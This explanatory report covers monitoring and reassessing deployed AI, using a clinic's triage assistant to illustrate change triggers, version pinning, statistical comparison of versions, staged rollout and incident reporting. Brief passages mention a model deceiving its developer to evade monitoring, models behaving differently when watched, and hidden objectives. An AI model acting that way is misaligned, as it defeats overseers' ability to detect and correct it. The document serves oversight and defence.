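Developers of the most capable models need to reassess how a model could be misused, and their first policies based the timing of these reassessments on the scale of training. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of further training. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set the triggers at a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements in training and use. Both companies have since revised their policies.

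A trigger based on compute is easy to check, but it misses capability gains from other sources. The same model can become much more capable when its developer connects it to a web browser or gives it longer to work on each problem.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models uses a broader test. A company that has signed it must update its risk report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or use, a serious incident or near miss involving it or a similar model, and new findings that cast doubt on the earlier tests. If the company is making the change, it must finish updating the report before release. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

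The code therefore includes all four kinds of trigger from the table. Most of them depend on the company's own judgement of what is "material", and a company that wants to release a model soon has a reason to decide that a change is not material. The six-month deadline is the easiest trigger for an outsider to check.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report some events to the state even if nobody has been harmed. Sidhu and colleagues explain that its definition of a reportable event includes a model deceiving its developer outside a test to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition, but the EU defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened.

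None of these reassessments can replace the clinic's own, because a new model may miss twice as many urgent patients even if hackers can do no more harm with it than with the old one.

### When the supplier changes the model underneath

The clinic's provider did not build the language model and may not know when it changes. CERRE finds that the AI Act gives little guidance on how companies in a supply chain should notify each other of modifications. The Act does require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The provider should use that agreement to require notice of every change to the model.

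Version pinning is the main technical protection. The provider's software requests a specific dated version of the model instead of whichever version is the supplier's latest, so the clinic can choose when to move to a new one.

Pinning a model version doesn't freeze the infrastructure that runs it. The three faults that affected Claude in 2025 were in that infrastructure, so customers who had pinned a version could still get worse answers. The provider should therefore also run a daily regression test, sending a fixed set of conversations with known answers and checking that the labels haven't changed.

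The choice of conversations matters more than their number. If a replacement model labels 1% of urgent cases differently, a test with 200 ordinary urgent cases has an 87% chance of including at least one changed label. If it labels 10% of borderline cases differently, a test with only 50 borderline cases has a 99% chance. A language model's answers also vary between runs, so the provider should first run the test repeatedly on the unchanged model to measure the normal variation.

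A pinned version eventually becomes unavailable. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. If the clinic's review takes six weeks and the replacement fails, the clinic has about two and a half weeks left to find an alternative. A provider should negotiate a longer notice period if it can, and start testing likely successors before the notice arrives.

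New versions may also appear faster than a clinic can review them. If a supplier released one every two weeks, there would be 26 a year, and a clinic that takes six weeks per review could review only eight or nine. The clinic can skip most new versions, but frequent releases may lead the supplier to retire old ones sooner, and the clinic has to respond when the version it uses is retired.

### Is the new version worse?

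Suppose the supplier announces that it will retire the model behind the clinic's assistant, and the provider builds a new version on the successor model. The clinic checks whether the change is material by giving both versions the same urgent cases and counting how many each one misses.

Before looking at any results, it sets a margin, the largest increase in the miss rate that it will accept. It chooses half a percentage point, or ten more missed patients a week, which is half of its overall tolerance and leaves some room for drift.

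Using the same cases for both versions saves a lot of work. Cases that both versions sort correctly, or both miss, contribute nothing to the difference between them. Only the cases where exactly one version is wrong matter. If these make up a share q of urgent cases and the margin is m, the number of cases needed is approximately

n = 8.6 × q / m²

With the factor of 8.6, a version that is worse by the full margin has at most a 5% chance of passing, and an equally good version has a 90% chance. Suppose each version misses 1% of urgent cases and half of those misses are shared. Then the old version alone misses 0.5% of urgent cases and the new version alone misses another 0.5%, so q is 1%.

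| Margin | Extra missed patients a week | Labelled urgent cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20 | 860 |
| 0.5 points | 10 | 3,400 |
| 0.25 points | 5 | 13,700 |

The clinic needs 3,400 cases, which is less than two weeks' worth. If it gave each version different patients instead, it would need about 6,800 for each, or 13,600 in all. It doesn't have to label new cases, because it already labels urgent conversations to calculate its weekly miss rate. It should not share the test cases with the provider, so that nobody can adjust the new version to fit them.

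Suppose both versions miss the same 17 of the 3,400 patients, the old one alone misses another 17, and the new one alone misses another 20. The new version's miss rate is then 0.09 percentage points higher, and the upper 95% confidence bound on the difference is 0.38 points. That bound is within the margin, so the new version passes. If the new version alone had missed 27 patients instead of 20, the measured difference would be 0.29 points, still below the margin, but the upper bound would be 0.62 points, which is above it. The clinic would then have to reject the version or test it on more cases.

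The stored cases slightly favour the old version because they leave out any urgent patient it missed without anyone finding out. The new version therefore gets no credit for catching similar cases. This makes the test a little too strict, which is safer than making it too lenient.

The clinic also has to check the routine cases. If the new version marked 9% of them as urgent instead of 5%, the nurses would get about 3,900 more calls a week.

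Overall results can hide harm to a small group. Only about 170 of the 3,400 patients would have written in a second language. Even if the new version made no new mistakes among them, by the rule of three, the rate of new mistakes could still be as high as 1.8%. The clinic can estimate the rate to within about 0.6 percentage points by adding all 2,600 of its stored second-language cases from the past six months.

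The test of a new version should check only a few groups, chosen beforehand because harm to them is plausible. Suppose it checked 20 separate groups, and a version as good as the current one had a 90% chance of passing each check. That version would pass all 20 only about 12% of the time. Staff who see good versions fail most of the time will soon start to explain failures away.

### Releasing the new version in stages

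Stored conversations can't show everything, because the patients in them were answering the old assistant's questions. The new version may ask different ones, or phrase them in a way that makes people give up. After the comparison, the clinic therefore lets the new version handle a small share of live conversations:

1. For one week, the new version sorts a copy of every live conversation, but nobody acts on its labels. This reveals technical faults such as cut-off messages.
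2. For two weeks, it handles 5% of conversations, chosen at random.
3. For two more weeks, it handles 25%.
4. If it has passed every stage, it takes over the rest.

With a week for the comparison, the whole review takes six weeks.

At the 5% stage, the new version receives about 100 urgent patients a week. If the clinic switches back whenever the new version misses four or more of them in a week, a version with the usual 1% miss rate has a 2% chance of triggering the switch in any given week, and a version that misses 5% has a 74% chance. Until the clinic switches back, the version that misses 5% misses four more patients a week than the old one would have, compared with 80 more if it had been released to everyone at once. The stage is too small to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, so the clinic needs the larger comparison first.

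The clinic cannot switch back to the old model, or roll back, once the supplier retires it, which could be the day the new version takes over. The provider should plan for at least a few weeks of overlap and test the rollback before relying on it.

Urgent repairs can't wait six weeks. If the current version is giving dangerous advice, the clinic should install the fix or switch to its fallback at once, and carry out the review afterwards.

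### Small changes that add up

Every update can pass its own review while the system slowly gets worse. If five updates in a row each raise the miss rate by 0.2 percentage points, each stays within a half-point margin, but together they double the miss rate from 1% to 2%.

A European Parliament draft of the AI Act, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, defined a substantial modification as "a modification or a series of modifications", but the final Act refers only to "a change". CERRE suggests that the AI Office could restore some of the draft's protection by periodically checking whether a series of smaller updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it would weigh the benefit against the extra burden on companies.

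The clinic should compare each new version with both the one now in use and the one it originally accepted, and apply the half-point margin to both comparisons. This solves much of the problem. US device law has a similar safeguard. When a manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an earlier one, the FDA compares it with the earlier device as it was before any changes made under that device's plan.

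The original version may later be unavailable, so the clinic should store that version's answers to a large set of cases at the start. Because those cases will become less typical over the years, the 2% limit on the live miss rate must also stay fixed across all updates.

### When reviews become paperwork

Too many reviews can be as bad as too few. CERRE argues that a very broad reading of "substantial modification" would discourage companies from improving their systems. The argument is sound, even though the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series it appeared in, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, would benefit from fewer assessments. If a new version would cut the clinic's miss rate from 1% to 0.7%, each week that a review delays it means six more missed patients.

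Frequent reviews also wear people out. A committee that approves a 40-page form every week will probably stop reading it, much as doctors learn to dismiss drug alerts. The clinic can avoid this by matching the effort to the change:

| Change or event | Response |
|---|---|
| New wording on the chat page | Automated regression test |
| Retraining on newer conversations of the same kind | Comparison on stored cases |
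| New language model, new group of patients, or a confirmed alarm | Full review with staged release |
| A year without a full review | Full review of the system as it now is |

The clinical safety lead should decide which row each change belongs in, because the person who wants to release the change will tend to pick the least demanding one. A change that fails its automated test should move down to the next row.

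The clinic could test whether the reviewers are paying attention by occasionally submitting, without telling them, a version that it knows misses 3% of urgent cases. With 3,400 cases, the comparison would almost certainly reveal the problem, so if the reviewers approved the version, the clinic would know that they had stopped reading the results. Counting rejections won't show this, since a careful provider may send only good versions.

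## How far do organisations monitor deployed AI, and what stops them?

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report monitoring at least some of it after deployment. Far fewer monitor most of their models, and nobody has measured on a similar scale whether the monitoring finds problems in time. Most of the figures below come from healthcare because there is much less data from other sectors.

### What practitioners say gets in the way

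In April and May 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI. The first two brought together 33 federal staff and 26 outside specialists, and the third had 157 participants. In all, about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, combined notes from the workshops with a review of 87 papers. Their report, which NIST published as AI 800-4, divides monitoring into six categories:

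| Category | Example question at the clinic | A reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the assistant still recognise urgent cases? | Trusted labels are scarce, late or expensive |
| Operations | Is the chat service available and fast enough? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Have nurses stopped questioning the assistant? | Few studies follow how users change their behaviour |
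| Security | Can patients trick the assistant to jump the queue? | A model may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does the clinic follow the law and its supplier's terms? | Rules keep changing and differ between countries |
| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups of patients now get worse care? | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show up in any one incident report |

Failures are hard to reconstruct when different organisations hold the logs. If the assistant classifies an urgent patient as routine, the clinic may have the conversation, the provider may have the instructions its software added, and the language-model company may have the record of which model version answered. Investigators may need all three to find the cause.

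Organisations also learn little from each other's failures. According to Rao and colleagues, no central body collects reports of AI incidents, and each public database uses its own criteria. Workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that companies have little incentive to report. Some didn't know where to report strange model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

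Organisations also struggle to monitor AI because employees use it through personal accounts that their employer can't see, and because suppliers add AI features to existing products faster than customers can check them. One participant described waiting months for permission to start a field study. Another expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

Rao and colleagues recorded practitioners' views but did not measure how well any monitoring works. About 84 of the 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, and only about 42 as deployers or distributors, though people could choose more than one role. The list of barriers is therefore a good guide to what specialists worry about, but it can't show which barrier causes the most harm.

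### How many hospitals monitor their models

The best figures come from a 2024 national survey of US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital. Of the 1,587 hospitals that used it, 79% evaluated or monitored models after deployment, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% did not know, which is worrying because the person who answered was typically the chief information officer.

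These figures probably overstate how common continuous monitoring is. The question covered "evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that checked a model once after installing it could answer yes. The answers were also self-reported, and only 51% of invited hospitals took part, although the researchers weighted the answers to compensate for this low response.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed the same survey but included hospitals whose models were not connected to their patient records. Of the 1,752 hospitals analysed, 53% monitored most or all of their models after deployment. About a third did not consistently check accuracy on their own patients, check for bias, or monitor after deployment, yet 28% of that group had already connected a generative model to their patient records.

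*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Stanford Health Care uses. Staff monitor whether each system is running properly, how well it performs and how it affects care, and the framework sets out specific actions to take when they find a problem. The example shows that a wealthy teaching hospital can monitor AI this closely, but it doesn't show that such monitoring is common.

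Newer and broader surveys provide weaker evidence. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) describes a survey of just over two dozen health-system leaders. More than 90% of their organisations had deployed AI from outside suppliers, but only 44% had a dedicated environment for testing it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*. In a sample that small, one different answer would change a percentage by about four points. TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* cites a 2025 cross-industry survey by Pacific AI, a vendor with an interest in the subject. In that survey, 48% of organisations monitored their AI for accuracy, drift and misuse.

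### What adverse-event reports miss

Regulators rely partly on reports from manufacturers, hospitals and patients. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the FDA's database of such reports and linked 943 of them, from 2010 to 2023, to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their manufacturers may report more diligently than others, so these products aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

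None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% gave no date, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional. For medical devices in general, the last two figures were 22% and 43%. The database recorded two deaths, but neither reporter attributed the death to the device.

Even complete forms would be a poor way to find drift, because each form records a single event and classes it as a malfunction, an injury or a death. A doctor who sees one patient whom the clinic's AI assistant sorted wrongly can't tell from that case whether the assistant's miss rate is 1% or 3%.

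A regulator who waited for these reports would probably miss many of the problems that lead to recalls. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices and found that 43 (4.8%) had been recalled. For 22 of the 43, they found no matching report in either the US database or a collection of safety notices from 18 European countries, though some matches may have failed because product names differed.

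The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Some faults may have first appeared long after authorisation, so this doesn't measure how long they went unnoticed. The most common problems were with how people used the device. These affected 12 of the 43 recalled devices, and a manufacturer can't easily see them from its own servers.

No study yet gives the rate of harm per use of medical AI, according to *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review. It cites an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, where 16% of the reports described actual harm and only 4% described near misses. Near misses normally outnumber injuries, so most near misses probably go unreported.

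### The provider knows the model, the deployer sees the outcome

A model can perform much worse for a deployer than its provider's figures suggest. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that predicts sepsis. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that the model scored 0.63, far below its advertised performance, when outside researchers tested it on other patients. A score of 1 means the model always ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A hospital that relied on the advertised figure would have had no reason to look for patients the model had missed.

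This dependence is common. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the supplier of their record system. The supplier knows when it changes a model and the hospital sees which patients get worse, but patients may have neither piece of information.

The split also leaves each organisation with too little data to detect problems quickly. Suppose twenty small clinics use the same triage assistant, and each sees and labels 100 urgent cases a week. An update to the language model raises the miss rate from 1% to 5% everywhere. With the cumulative-sum chart described earlier, a clinic working alone would need about seven weeks to detect the rise. By then, the twenty clinics would have missed about 560 more patients than usual. If they pooled their counts, they would have 2,000 labels a week and could detect the rise in about three days, after about 34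 extra misses. Both detection times exclude the time needed for labelling.

Pooling can also hide a local problem. If the miss rate rose to 5% at just one clinic, perhaps because its chat software cut off long messages, the pooled rate would rise only from 1% to 1.2%. So each clinic also needs its own chart.

### Contracts, shared logs and independent monitors

A contract could require every clinic to send the provider a weekly report of the model version, the number of urgent cases labelled, the number missed and the date of any local change. The provider would have to send back the pooled results and warn all its customers when one of them finds a serious fault. This would avoid much of the legal difficulty that Rao and colleagues describe, which arises when activity logs contain personal data or when privacy promises to business customers block sharing. However, a small clinic can rarely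 dictate such terms to a large software company.

When the counts show a problem, investigators need more detail. If every company attaches the same case number and the exact time to its log entries, investigators can reconstruct the history of one decision without anyone having permanent access to all the conversations. The most important detail to log is the model version, because if misses began on the day it changed, the clinic can stop searching its own software for the cause.

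Independent monitors have less reason to hide bad results, but they need access. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. An outside monitor who receives only the provider's summary charts may do no better.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure for outside assessors. The assessors interview everyone from managers to the people the system affects, examine data and test results, rate the system against a list of good practices, and recommend improvements. The researchers tried the procedure on a large private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The assessments found problems specific to each system, and six experts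 gave mostly favourable opinions of the procedure. Two trials can't show that assessed systems later cause less harm, and occasional assessments would miss a bad update made between them.

### Proposals for incident governance

In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues proposed a set of monitoring guidelines and a standard form for reporting incidents. They want organisations to:

- monitor riskier systems more often and in more detail, and revise the plan after updates or changes of use;
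- set a target for the average time to detection, and escalate, for instance to an outside audit, if they miss it;
- write down how many false and missed alarms they will accept, and recalibrate their monitors on a schedule and after major changes;
- keep tamper-evident logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and changes to safeguards;
- record how many people an incident affected, for how long and how badly;
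- collect as little personal data as possible.

Their form lets a reporter complete the report in stages and mark each date or number as known, estimated or unknown. That would help early in an incident, when requiring certainty could delay the first report.

Organisations have tried parts of this. The European Commission already treats incident reporting as a staged process, and the AI Act requires monitoring in proportion to risk, though that duty has no practical effect yet. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Eight explicitly offered rewards for reporting security flaws, and six explicitly described monitoring their models' outputs. Only two, Microsoft and NVIDIA, described ways to trace or monitor their AI after others had built on it or passed on its output. These are public commitments, and the developers' actual practice may be better or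 worse. Sidhu and colleagues report no trial of the guidelines or the form as a whole.

The target for detection time can be misleading because an average covers only the incidents that somebody found. Suppose a company finds eight incidents after one day each and two after 100 days each. Its average is 20.8 days. If it stopped looking for slow, hidden harm, it would find only the first eight, and its average would fall to one day. Sidhu and colleagues also want organisations to reduce the number of undetected incidents, but that number is much harder to measure. A company could estimate it through fault injection, which means planting faults and counting how many its monitors find. To measure detection time, the company also has to know when each incident began, and about a third of the device reports lacked that date.

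### Objections to self-monitoring

A provider that monitors its own system can influence what counts as a failure, and it may lose customers if the results are bad. One NIST workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. Providers can fairly reply that they have the data and expertise, and that no outsider could watch every system every day. A practical compromise is for the provider to do the daily monitoring and an outsider to check a sample of it.

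The same check would work for the clinic's own labels. Suppose its clinicians review 1,000 suspected misses in three months, confirm 260 and reject 740. An outside clinician rereads 100 of the rejected cases and judges 10 urgent. About 74 of the 740 were probably real misses, so the true total would be about 334, more than a quarter higher than the clinic's count of 260. At three minutes a case, the outside check would take five hours.

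Critics also argue that dashboards encourage people to focus on what is easy to count. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it, and the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are plentiful. The clinic's chat assistant could be fast, always available and have excellent ratings while its miss rate tripled. Easy measures are still worth keeping because they reveal outages within minutes. But managers should not judge the assistant by them, and the clinic should display the miss rate most prominently on the dashboard even though it arrives late.

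For small deployers, the most serious objection to monitoring is the staff time and money it requires. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement warns that most health systems lack the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring, and that no off-the-shelf tool yet tracks performance continuously, breaks it down by patient group and detects drift as it happens. Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to check their models for accuracy and bias. Pooling counts would reduce the resources needed for the statistics, but someone at each clinic would still have to label cases, which would take five hours a week for 100 cases at three minutes each. A clinic that can't spare that time to check a system that sorts emergencies should probably use the system for something less dangerous, such as booking appointments.

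Finally, human overseers often miss the errors they are supposed to catch. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that overseers may fail to notice a wrong output or fail to intervene, and can add errors of their own. Poor design can also create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means, as at the bank whose loan officers have thirty seconds to check each score.

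Gaube and colleagues still favour human oversight, but in several layers. At the clinic, a nurse would correct individual decisions, an analyst would look for patterns over weeks, and a compliance officer could order changes. Each would need training, time and the authority to act. Gaube and colleagues draw on research in several disciplines, but they present the proposal as a framework to build on and have not shown that it reduces harm.

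The authority to act may be the scarcest of these. The professional association ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 specialists in auditing, security and related fields. Many were not confident that their organisation could stop an AI system quickly during a security incident, and the poll also found uncertainty about who would be accountable if the system caused harm. Better monitoring would not help such an organisation much until it decided who may switch the system off.
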